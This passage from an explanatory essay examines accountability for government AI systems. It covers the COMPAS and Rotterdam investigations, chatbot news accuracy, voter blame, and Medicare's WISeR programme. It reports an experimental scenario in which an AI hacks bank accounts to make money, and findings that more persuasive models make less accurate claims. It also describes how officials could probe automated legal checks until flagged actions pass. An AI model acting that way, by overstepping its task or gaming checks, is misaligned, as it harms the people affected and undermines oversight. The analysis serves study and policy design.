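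It is less clear that judges should also review the criterion itself more closely. American judges apply their strictest tests to classifications such as race and religion. The Constitution gives no special protection to people with untidy paperwork or people whose care saves little money. If judges applied strict review whenever a model disadvantaged a group, they would have to review nearly every decision, because any ranking disadvantages somebody.

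Reviewing AI decisions more closely than human ones could also push agencies back towards human decisions that are no fairer. The Miami judges who disagreed so widely about asylum would face less scrutiny than a consistent model. Agencies might also describe their systems as advisory, which was enough for the court in Wisconsin to allow the use of COMPAS. A court could avoid both problems by asking how much a score actually influenced the decision, as the EU's court did with SCHUFA, and by comparing the system's results with those of the officials who would otherwise decide.

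## Journalists, whistleblowers and public-records requests

A reporter can investigate any system without showing an injury or getting permission, whereas a judge has to wait for somebody with standing to sue, and most auditors measure what an agency or a statute requires. Reporters can't order an agency to change anything, but publicity can prompt people with that power to act. The UK Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions linked to the Post Office's Horizon software only after a television drama about them.

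The best-known investigation of an algorithm is ProPublica's test of COMPAS, one of the most widely used tools for predicting reoffending. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, had asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study whether such scores were biased. ProPublica ran its own test after the commission said it wasn't doing that study.

### COMPAS: the outcomes without the formula

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used public records to examine the algorithm's scores. They chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. When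 they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% contained errors. They then looked at who had been arrested again within two years.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, described the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, according to ProPublica. The reporters could test the scores anyway, because they knew what people had done afterwards. They counted a medium or high score as "higher risk":

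| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because of the two middle rows, while Northpointe pointed to the kind of comparison in the last row. These standards conflict because the groups reoffend at different rates, and a formula shows by how much. If $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, $V$ the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and $T$ the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk, then the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly rates higher risk is

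$$F = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-V}{V}\cdot T.$$

If COMPAS had had the same $V$ (63%) and $T$ (72%) for both groups, reoffending rates of 51% and 39% would still have produced an $F$ of about 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones. So most of the gap that ProPublica found would remain even in a tool that fully met Northpointe's standard. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares more about $F$. All these figures use arrests to measure crime, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the 51% partly reflects that difference in policing.

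ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after it adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending. This is weaker evidence, because the result depends on how the reporters adjusted for age and past crimes, and they couldn't compare their adjustment with the formula used to produce the scores.

Other researchers reused the data, and Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the two-year dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders. This inflated the first and last rows of the table but had little effect on the middle two, which are calculated separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding held, and outsiders could confirm this only because ProPublica had published its data.

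The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the analysis in the Loomis case, two months after it appeared. The court required a written warning, which had to mention that studies had raised questions about the tool's treatment of minority offenders.

### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed more than 100 records requests across a dozen countries for the code, model files and training data of systems that score people on benefits (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Only Rotterdam handed over its model, which the city had used since 2017 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud.

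Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that getting everything from the city took nearly two years. The city first sent the source code, a list of variables and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising each variable instead. The reporters opened the file behind the charts and found that the city had accidentally included the training data, without names or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, they decided to use the data and delete it after publication.

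The model combined 500 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used 315 variables, including age, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of its 30,000 recipients in an average year based on the scores.

To isolate the effect of sex, the reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. This method can also show that a raw difference is misleading. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but listing everyone as having one child raised the flagging rate to only 1.09 times the normal rate. Most of the raw difference therefore came from other things parents tend to have in common. When the reporters combined several characteristics, a migrant mother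 was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

ProPublica had outcomes but no formula. Lighthouse had the formula but never learned which people in the data had committed fraud, so it couldn't calculate error rates for each group. The data was also unrepresentative, with only 52 people under 27 when a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Some of the altered records described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child, but a test on synthetic data gave mostly similar results.

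Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It also confirmed that it had never used a script in its code that checked whether some groups were over-represented among those flagged. But according to the account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already suspended the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. Lighthouse's work, published in 2023, explained a system that auditors had already helped to stop, but it is useful to people contesting past investigations and to other cities considering a similar model.

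Simply asking an agency what it has checked can expose gaps in its checks. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

Lighthouse's method would work well on the home-care ranking, but a reporter would first need a reason to ask for both versions of the model.

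### Whether coverage changes what officials do

Comparing politicians who get a lot of coverage with those who get little proves nothing by itself, because energetic politicians attract reporters and interested voters buy newspapers. Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, a working paper published in a journal in 2010, found a way round this. A newspaper writes more about a member of the US Congress when more of its readers live in that member's district, and newspaper markets often cross district borders for reasons unrelated to politics. For each district $d$ they calculated

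$$\text{Congruence}_d = \sum_m \text{MarketShare}_{md} \times \text{ReaderShare}_{md}.$$

A newspaper's market share is its share of sales in the district, and its reader share is the proportion of its readers who live there. If one paper has 60% of local sales and 90% of its readers in the district, and another has 40% of sales and 10% of its readers there, congruence is 0.58.

Moving from 0 to 1 on this scale was associated with 46% more appearances by the district's representative as a witness at congressional hearings. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records was about 25% smaller, which suggests that members paid more attention to their constituents and less to their party. Federal spending was about 10% higher in congruent counties, but only 3–5% higher when Snyder and Strömberg relied on changes caused by redrawn borders. Voters in congruent areas knew more about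 their own representative but no more about their senators, so the results probably don't just reflect greater interest in politics.

Real districts differ by less than the full range from 0 to 1. A typical difference of 0.24 (one standard deviation) would mean roughly 9% more appearances. Extra federal money for a district is also an odd measure of good government, since other districts help pay for it.

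The home-care agency answers to a state legislature, which reporters usually cover less. Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the same design to 2000–2022. State legislators who got more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and stayed closer to the typical voter in their district. Coverage also increased incumbents' electoral advantage, so it doesn't always make officials easier to remove.

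In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a newspaper closed, apparently because lenders expected weaker monitoring. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022) found that penalties for violations at companies' local facilities rose by 15% after a local newspaper closed.

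This research concerns scrutiny in general, and a reporter who attends every council meeting may still know nothing about the council's software. Few newsrooms can analyze how a model works, and doing so for one city takes them years.

### Trade secrets and refusals

Most requests for records about algorithms go worse than Lighthouse's did in Rotterdam. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, tried to learn about Fraudcaster, a commercial tool for detecting benefit fraud. Many agencies never answered, which is illegal. Others released contracts that required the vendor to test the tool, but resisted releasing the results, saying they were proprietary or confidential.

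In Michigan, a system called MiDAS wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people. Feathers puts its error rate at 93%. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer for some of those people still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm, and lawyers had learned most of what they did know from lawsuits. More than 30 state legislators sponsored a bill in 2021 to have an independent expert audit the code, but the bill never got out of committee.

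Reporters can sometimes investigate a system without its code. They could do this with COMPAS because Florida publishes criminal records by name, so anyone could look up what happened to a defendant. Home-care files contain medical histories, so no agency should release them by name, though it could still publish monthly totals. The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba would go further and make governments disclose a system's inputs and their weights whenever the system takes away someone's liberty or property. A similar rule for benefit applications would expose the change in the home-care ranking, provided the agency had to republish the weights after every retraining.

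### Fewer people who know

Reporters often depend on an insider to tell them what to ask for. In 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that the company's staff could access subpostmasters' Horizon accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

An agency that replaces its caseworkers with a model has fewer insiders who could tell a reporter about a questionable criterion. Suppose each person who knows about the criterion has an independent 1% chance of doing so. If 200 caseworkers apply it, the chance that at least one talks is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. If only five engineers know, the chance is about 5%, and if retraining changed the weights without anyone noticing, it is zero.

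The real difference is probably smaller, because caseworkers in one office share a culture and may all regard the practice as normal and stay silent. An engineer can also supply much better evidence, since a copy of the model proves what it does to every applicant, while a caseworker can describe only her own files. Written instructions to an AI system are also useful evidence, as the ChatGPT prompt was in the humanities grants case.

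The engineer may have little legal protection, though. The main US federal whistleblower law covers disclosures about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and specific dangers to public health or safety. A lawful change in how an agency weighs need against savings might not fit any of these categories. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but Ana's problem is not that kind of risk.

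### Readers who get their news from chatbots

Even a good investigation has little effect if people don't hear about it or hear an inaccurate version. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, for example when the cited page didn't support the claim. Another measure, accuracy, was a significant problem in 20%. The raters' employers compete with these assistants for audiences, which may have made them strict. The answers also date from mid-2025, and the BBC's results had improved since an earlier round, from 51% of answers with significant problems to 37%.

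Newer systems do better on some tests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Four scored above 90%, but accuracy fell by 16–17% on average in a smaller test without answer options. All six did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

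The chatbots had more trouble with questions that contained a subtle false detail. Those that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. This could mislead people trying to understand a decision about themselves. If Ana wrongly believes the state cut the home-care programme's budget and asks why, a chatbot may explain a cut that never happened.

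Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across its international survey use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Press Gazette reports that weekly use isn't rising in the UK or the US. Some users check what chatbots tell them. In 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. If they remember correctly, that would be nearly half of the users.

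Lost income may threaten investigations more than inaccurate summaries do. The EBU report mentions that visits to the *Financial Times* from search fell by 25–30% as search engines and assistants answered more questions directly. A newsroom that loses readers this way has less money for a two-year fight over public records.

AI can also make investigations cheaper. The Invisible Institute, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, trained a machine-learning tool to search thousands of police misconduct files, and found 54 allegations about the handling of missing-person cases over four years. The resulting series, made with the newsroom City Bureau, won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. If an agency released thousands of benefit appeals, a reporter could use a language model in the same way to sort them by the reason each one succeeded, which agencies often don't do themselves. She can catch the model's false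 alarms by reading every file it picks out, but she also needs to read a random sample of the rest to check for files it missed.

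## Elections and legislatures

Courts mostly leave a lawful change of weights to politicians, so whether savings should count as much as need in the home-care ranking is a question for the legislature and, eventually, for voters. The legislature can settle it directly by writing the weights into the statute. Voters can only choose between candidates, and for an election to correct a criterion, five conditions have to hold:

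1. Enough voters learn about the criterion.
2. They hold someone on the ballot responsible for it.
3. They care about it more than about the other issues that divide the candidates.
4. At least one candidate would change it.
5. That candidate can still change it after winning.

The change in the home-care ranking fails the first condition because nobody knows about it. If a reporter exposed it just before an election for governor, the later conditions could still fail. The governor might blame the vendor, and her opponent might like the savings too. Even if the opponent won after promising to restore the old weights, he might find that the vendor had retired the old model.

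### One vote for many issues

Suppose Party A would keep the equal weights and Party B would put need first again. The parties also disagree about tax, and all 100 voters care more about tax than about home care:

| Voters | Want need to come first? | Prefer on tax | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Party A | Party A |
| 30 | Yes | Party B | Party B |
| 15 | No | Party A | Party A |
| 15 | No | Party B | Party B |

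Party A wins 55 to 45 and keeps weights that 70 voters oppose. But if six of the 40 voters in the first row put home care ahead of tax, Party B would win 51 to 49. A small group can therefore decide a close election if it feels strongly enough.

Most voters will never apply for home care, and they may misjudge what applicants want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about AI in decisions on social benefits. People who received benefits were more sceptical of AI than people who didn't. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients trusted it, even when the researchers paid them for guessing correctly.

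Elections bundle issues together, but a legislature can hold a hearing or pass a law on home care alone. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and recommend a policy, can also focus on a single issue. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, warns that elections could come to "merely reshuffle the supervisory committee" of an automated state, and he recommends such assemblies. Ireland used one before its referendum on abortion. They are expensive, but Sorota expects AI to make them cheaper by translating and summarising discussions. An assembly could debate how much need should count against savings, but someone would first have to notice the issue.

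### Whether voters reward and punish sensibly

*Retrospective voting* means rewarding or punishing a government for its record. It demands less of voters than comparing policies does, because they only have to notice that something went badly and blame the people in office. Political scientists disagree about how well voters do even this.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US election returns with disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* adds that relief spending had grown thirteenfold since 1988, while spending on preparedness had stayed flat.

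Auditing an AI system is a kind of preparedness. A governor gets no credit when an audit stops a bad retraining before anyone loses a home-care place, whereas compensating victims after a scandal makes the news. A politician who thinks only about votes would therefore spend too little on audits. But the voters in Healy and Malhotra's study may have failed to notice preparedness rather than opposed it, in which case publicity could help.

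Achen and Bartels are more pessimistic. In *Blind Retrospection*, they argue that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. Sharks killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916, and Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. Yet they found no such punishment for the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed far more Americans. Their explanation is that people in pain blame the government only when someone offers a believable story connecting it to the harm.

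Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall tested the shark claim on every fatal attack in US history and every presidential election from 1872 to 2012. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* they report no systematic effect. The New Jersey result also shrank when they changed the statistical model or corrected errors in the data, and similar results appeared in places without attacks. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that Fowler and Hall had ignored the politics of the period and made statistical mistakes of their own. According to *Just when you thought it was safe to go back* (2019), an account of the exchange, Achen and Bartels also wouldn't expect a typical shark attack to affect a presidential election. They think 1916 was different because the attacks caused large economic losses and people explicitly blamed the president.

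Even voters who punish a government for bad luck may be behaving sensibly. The economist Chris Blattman points out that they have trouble telling bad luck from bad performance. He summarises research from India in which voters punished the ruling party for bad weather, but fewer did so when the government responded vigorously. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg add that a disaster can reveal how well a government prepared. Suppose half of all governments prepare properly, and a storm causes severe damage under 30% of prepared governments and 80% of unprepared ones. If the damage is severe, the chance that the government had prepared falls from 50% to about 27%. A voter could reasonably vote against it without thinking that it caused the storm.

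Like the storm, false debts on the scale of Robodebt give voters evidence about their government, in this case about how carefully ministers supervised the system. An unpublicized change in the home-care weights causes no visible damage, so even perfectly rational voters would have nothing to react to.

### The Dutch and Australian elections

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits affair on 15 January 2021, and the country voted two months later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The four governing parties together rose from 76 seats to 78 and eventually formed another government. The Socialist Party of Renske Leijten, who had helped to expose the affair, fell from 14 seats to nine.

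The pandemic dominated the campaign, and voters who wanted to punish someone had no obvious way to do it, since the Labour Party, then in opposition, had governed with Rutte from 2012 to 2017. Voters also had less to correct, because the highest administrative court had already ended the all-or-nothing repayments. The governing parties might have gained more seats without the scandal, so the seat totals don't show how much it hurt them.

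Dutch voters can also choose an individual from a party's list, and about 340,000 chose Pieter Omtzigt, Leijten's ally in the affair, although he didn't lead his party. The new party he founded in 2023 won 20 seats that November and joined the next government, which put Sandra Palmen in charge of compensation. The affair did have electoral consequences, but they came almost three years later and through one unusually popular politician.

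Australians voted in May 2019 while the government was still averaging people's incomes to calculate welfare debts. They re-elected the government of Scott Morrison, who had been minister for social services when the Robodebt proposal went to cabinet in 2015. Hundreds of tribunal rulings had found the averaging unlawful, but they were still unpublished, and the government did not concede the point in court until six months later.

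The May 2022 election came too late to end Robodebt, which had stopped using income averaging two and a half years earlier. The Labor opposition promised a royal commission into the scheme and won, though living costs and climate policy were more prominent in the campaign. Its ministers had reason to hold an inquiry that their predecessors had reason to avoid. The commission's documents then led to further compensation.

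### England's exam grades in 2020

England's government corrected an algorithm much faster, and without an election. After the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, teachers submitted expected grades for their pupils and ranked them in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a formula that gave most schools roughly the same spread of grades as in previous years, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier results. If nobody at a school had recently earned an A in physics, even its top-ranked physics pupil was unlikely to get one. For very small classes, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

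Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The formula had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. Pupils protested in the streets, lawyers prepared to sue, and MPs from the governing party heard from furious families. On 17 August the government announced that pupils would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. Scotland had abandoned a similar system six days earlier.

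The exam grades were easier to correct than the home-care ranking. Hundreds of thousands of pupils, in every constituency, got their results on the same morning. Many soon learned what grades their teachers had proposed, so they could see how far the formula had lowered their results. Everyone knew the government was responsible, and it could readily use the teachers' grades instead. Ana, by contrast, gets her letter alone and has no earlier ranking to compare it with.

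The quick switch to teachers' grades raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from about 28% under the formula to about 38%, compared with about 25% the year before. Some universities then had more qualified applicants than places. Political pressure removed a criterion that families thought unfair, but nobody had time to test whether the teachers' grades were fairer between pupils.

### Whom people blame

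Later that month Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The formula had done roughly what Ofqual designed it to do. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's top official also left, while the education secretary stayed for another year. If voters accept such explanations, the second condition fails, because they are blaming an algorithm, which they can't vote out.

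Experiments have produced mixed results on how often people accept a government's excuse that an algorithm was to blame. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by officials, but less responsible when an outside company had developed the algorithm. A government might therefore escape some blame by buying a system it could have built, and contractors help develop most US federal AI systems.

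*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found the opposite among 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. They blamed it more when they learned how deserving the victims were, which suggests that reporters can restore some of the lost blame by telling victims' stories. The results may differ because the Dutch experiment concerned discrimination rather than administrative errors, or because of the country or political system.

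In *The algorithm let them do it*, participants held a biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had advised on the decision, but human advice had about the same effect. In an American survey, respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge no less when an algorithm had recommended probation, and its advice did not affect whether they would vote for the judge. The survey is unusual in asking about votes, and its results give officials little reason to expect that an algorithm will protect them at an election.

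When an AI system chooses its own methods, voters may blame it more than the official who used it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a user who tells an AI system to make money, after which it hacks into bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. The sample is small and the user in the story is a private person, but a minister who told a system to "reduce waiting times" might also be blamed less than the system if it did so by refusing difficult cases.

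Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that no existing institution can hold autonomous AI to account, because AI isn't a legal person and sanctions can't influence it. This argument is weaker for decisions about benefits and exams. English pupils, for example, could influence the ministers who had adopted the grading formula, so they didn't need to influence the formula itself.

### Trust and a sense of control

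Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how people react when they learn about the risks of delegating government work to AI. They showed each of 1,201 people in the UK three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and assessing defendants for bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added a paragraph on a single risk, either that the state would become dependent on AI, that people couldn't effectively contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

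Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, for example about whether "anonymous forces" beyond their control made decisions affecting their lives:

| Description | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | About 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to contest | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to understand | 5.43 |

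In a study by Wuttke and colleagues, hearing only about the benefits of government AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though participants felt slightly less in control. Mentioning any of the three risks pushed trust below the level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI. The researchers call the danger "failure by success", in which early gains in speed win support, governments adopt more AI, and the public learns about the risks once the systems are hard to remove.

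The effects are large, but the added paragraphs described problems that people would normally have to discover for themselves, and participants answered the questions immediately after reading them. The experiment also didn't measure votes. Someone who feels that anonymous forces run the country might vote for a candidate who promises to remove the AI, or might stop voting. If voters hear only about the benefits, as the governing party would prefer, the trust results suggest that they would reward that party for delegating to AI.

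Publicity about human failings can also increase support for AI. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people find AI decisions less problematic if they first think about bias in human decisions. A campaign to automate asylum rulings could effectively use the wide disagreement among the Miami asylum judges. Voters could therefore push a government to delegate either more or less to AI.

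### AI that persuades voters

AI can also affect what voters believe about a criterion. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

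Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Further training and better instructions increased the models' persuasiveness more than personalising the arguments did. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

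A government could use such a chatbot to defend the new home-care weights with invented savings, and an opponent could use one to exaggerate the harm. Neither study shows that this would decide an election. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot and mostly heard one side, whereas voters can end the chat and also hear from the other campaign, their friends and the press. Both studies measured stated opinions, and any change in these may fade before people vote. But voters know few facts about an obscure matter like the home-care weights, so they may be more likely to believe a confident false explanation.

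### Rules that a later government can exploit

A change of government helped to expose Robodebt. Peterson considers the opposite possibility, that a new government misuses the AI system it inherits and the rules meant to keep that system accountable.

The legality of many possible government actions is open to dispute. An agency that uses AI at scale can't send every disputed case to a lawyer, so it needs standard checks that pass an action or flag it for review. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". Stable checks and good records help an honest overseer, but they also let a dishonest successor see why an action was flagged, revise it and submit it again.

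A governor might want to direct home-care places to counties that voted for her. A rule that named those counties would be flagged. Her staff might then try other criteria, such as distance to a hospital, the age of local housing or the closure of a clinic, until they found one that favoured those counties and was not flagged. If human caseworkers allocated the places, she would have to persuade hundreds of them to cooperate.

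In Peterson's model, let $\rho$ be the chance that one attempt passes and is harmful enough to matter, and $\psi$ the chance that it then stays in force long enough to have an effect. If a government can make $M$ attempts at each of $N$ decision points, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-\rho\psi)^{MN}.$$

With illustrative values of $\rho = 0.01$, $\psi = 0.5$, $M = 10$ and $N = 20$, this is about 63%. If outside reviewers halve the number of attempts and faster courts halve $\psi$, it falls to about 22%.

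Standardising the checks has two effects on the total risk. It makes openly unlawful acts easier to catch, but it also makes the checks easier to learn. The numbers below are invented to show how the effects can combine:

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes the checks succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% | 28% |
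| High | 10% | 30% | 37% |

The first round of rules helps a lot because it stops blatant abuse. Later rounds may do more to help a dishonest government evade the checks. The humanities grants case was closer to blatant abuse, since DOGE's staff left behind a crude prompt and explanations that named protected groups. Officials with an automated legal check could have reworded the prompt until its results passed.

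Peterson also explains why an honest government might leave the danger in place. Pressure to cut costs leads agencies to adopt AI faster than legislatures can build safeguards, which need laws, staff and money. Rebuilding the system after the pressure eases is expensive, so the next government repairs only part of it.

Peterson's argument is theoretical, with predictions but no data. Peterson also assumes that clearer rules would leave most of the ambiguity in place. If the home-care statute fixed the weight on need at 0.8 and listed every other factor the agency could use, the governor's staff would have far fewer options to try. Peterson accepts that the danger could shrink or disappear if rules removed enough of the ambiguity.

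Legislators who take the argument seriously can still keep records and audits. According to Peterson, records that help outsiders review a decision reduce the risk, while stable feedback that helps insiders revise their attempts increases it. A legislature could require the home-care agency to publish every change to the ranking, and have an independent office run the legal checks and limit how often the governor's staff can resubmit a rejected proposal. It would have to pass such a law before it knew who the next governor would be.

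## How each mechanism has worked on Medicare's AI review programme

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) is a real programme, unlike the invented home-care ranking. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began it in January 2026, and it has already drawn complaints, official warnings, press investigations, votes in Congress and a lawsuit over records. WISeR requires advance approval for 13 kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The programme covers traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

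### How the companies decide and what they earn

CMS chose one technology company for each state. A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company uses AI or similar tools to help check the medical records against Medicare's coverage rules. If the company refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

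The regional contractors that pay Medicare's bills must follow the WISeR company's decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, therefore concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS had effectively transferred the decision to the companies. CMS pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the savings, "calculated from requests that did not result in a paid claim".

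CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how CMS calculates a company's payment for a refused request. CMS starts with the average cost of the treatment in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality score. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the company's share at up to 20% of the savings. At 20%, a company would earn $1,000 for refusing a $5,000 treatment and nothing for approving it.

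A company could therefore earn more by refusing borderline requests, especially for expensive treatments. If engineers compared several versions of the model and kept the one that earned the most, the criterion could shift from medical need towards price without anyone telling the model to do this or changing the coverage rules. The human baseline is also biased, towards more treatment, because traditional Medicare pays doctors for each treatment they provide.

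### How far the safeguards offset the incentive

A licensed clinician must review every refusal. The companies bear the cost of all resubmissions and get at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, so careless refusals cost them money. They get no payment for a refusal reversed on resubmission or appeal. CMS also audits their decisions and can cut their pay, demand a corrective plan or expel them from the programme.

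Losing the payment after an appeal is a weak deterrent by itself, because apart from the cost of the extra reviews, the company is no worse off than if it had approved the request. Appeals also come late. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that patients and doctors can appeal a denied claim, but by then the patient has usually had the treatment and risked having to pay for it. If the patient goes without treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its payment unless the doctor resubmits the request successfully. In Medicare Advantage, patients left nearly nine in ten denials unchallenged.

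The penalty for inaccurate decisions may also be small. According to EFF, CMS's reporting guide shows that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company earns $10 million from 10,000 justified refusals, then adds 1,500 wrongful ones that nobody overturns. Even after a 10% cut, the company earns $10.35 million. This leaves out the cost of the clinicians. Expulsion would cost the company far more than 10%, but CMS can expel it for wrongful refusals only if CMS's audits find them.

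TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports the criticism that the clinicians may also defer to the software. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, Cohere Health, the company for Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and is "never used to deny care". That would protect patients, but not completely, because if the software approves tidy files at once and sends untidy ones to a clinician who can refuse them, two equally ill patients have different chances of approval.

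### What happened, in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | CMS announces WISeR; the American Medical Association warns that the payment method could lead to wrongful denials |
| 18 December 2025 | Four senators ask GAO whether CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress |
| January 2026 | Reviews begin; EFF requests records on 29 January |
| January–March 2026 | CMS writes to four of the six companies about their performance |
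| March 2026 | *The Seattle Times* reports delays and denials; EFF sues on 25 March |
| 12 May 2026 | GAO finds that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress |
| 9 June 2026 | A House committee votes to cut off its funding |
| 16 July 2026 | The Senate declines to take up a repeal |
| 8 September 2026 | EFF publishes about 1,000 pages of records |
| 26–27 October 2026 | Researchers report a fall in treatments; CMS's letters become public |
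| 11 December 2026 | Temporary government funding, which has kept WISeR running, is due to expire |

### Complaints and CMS's warnings

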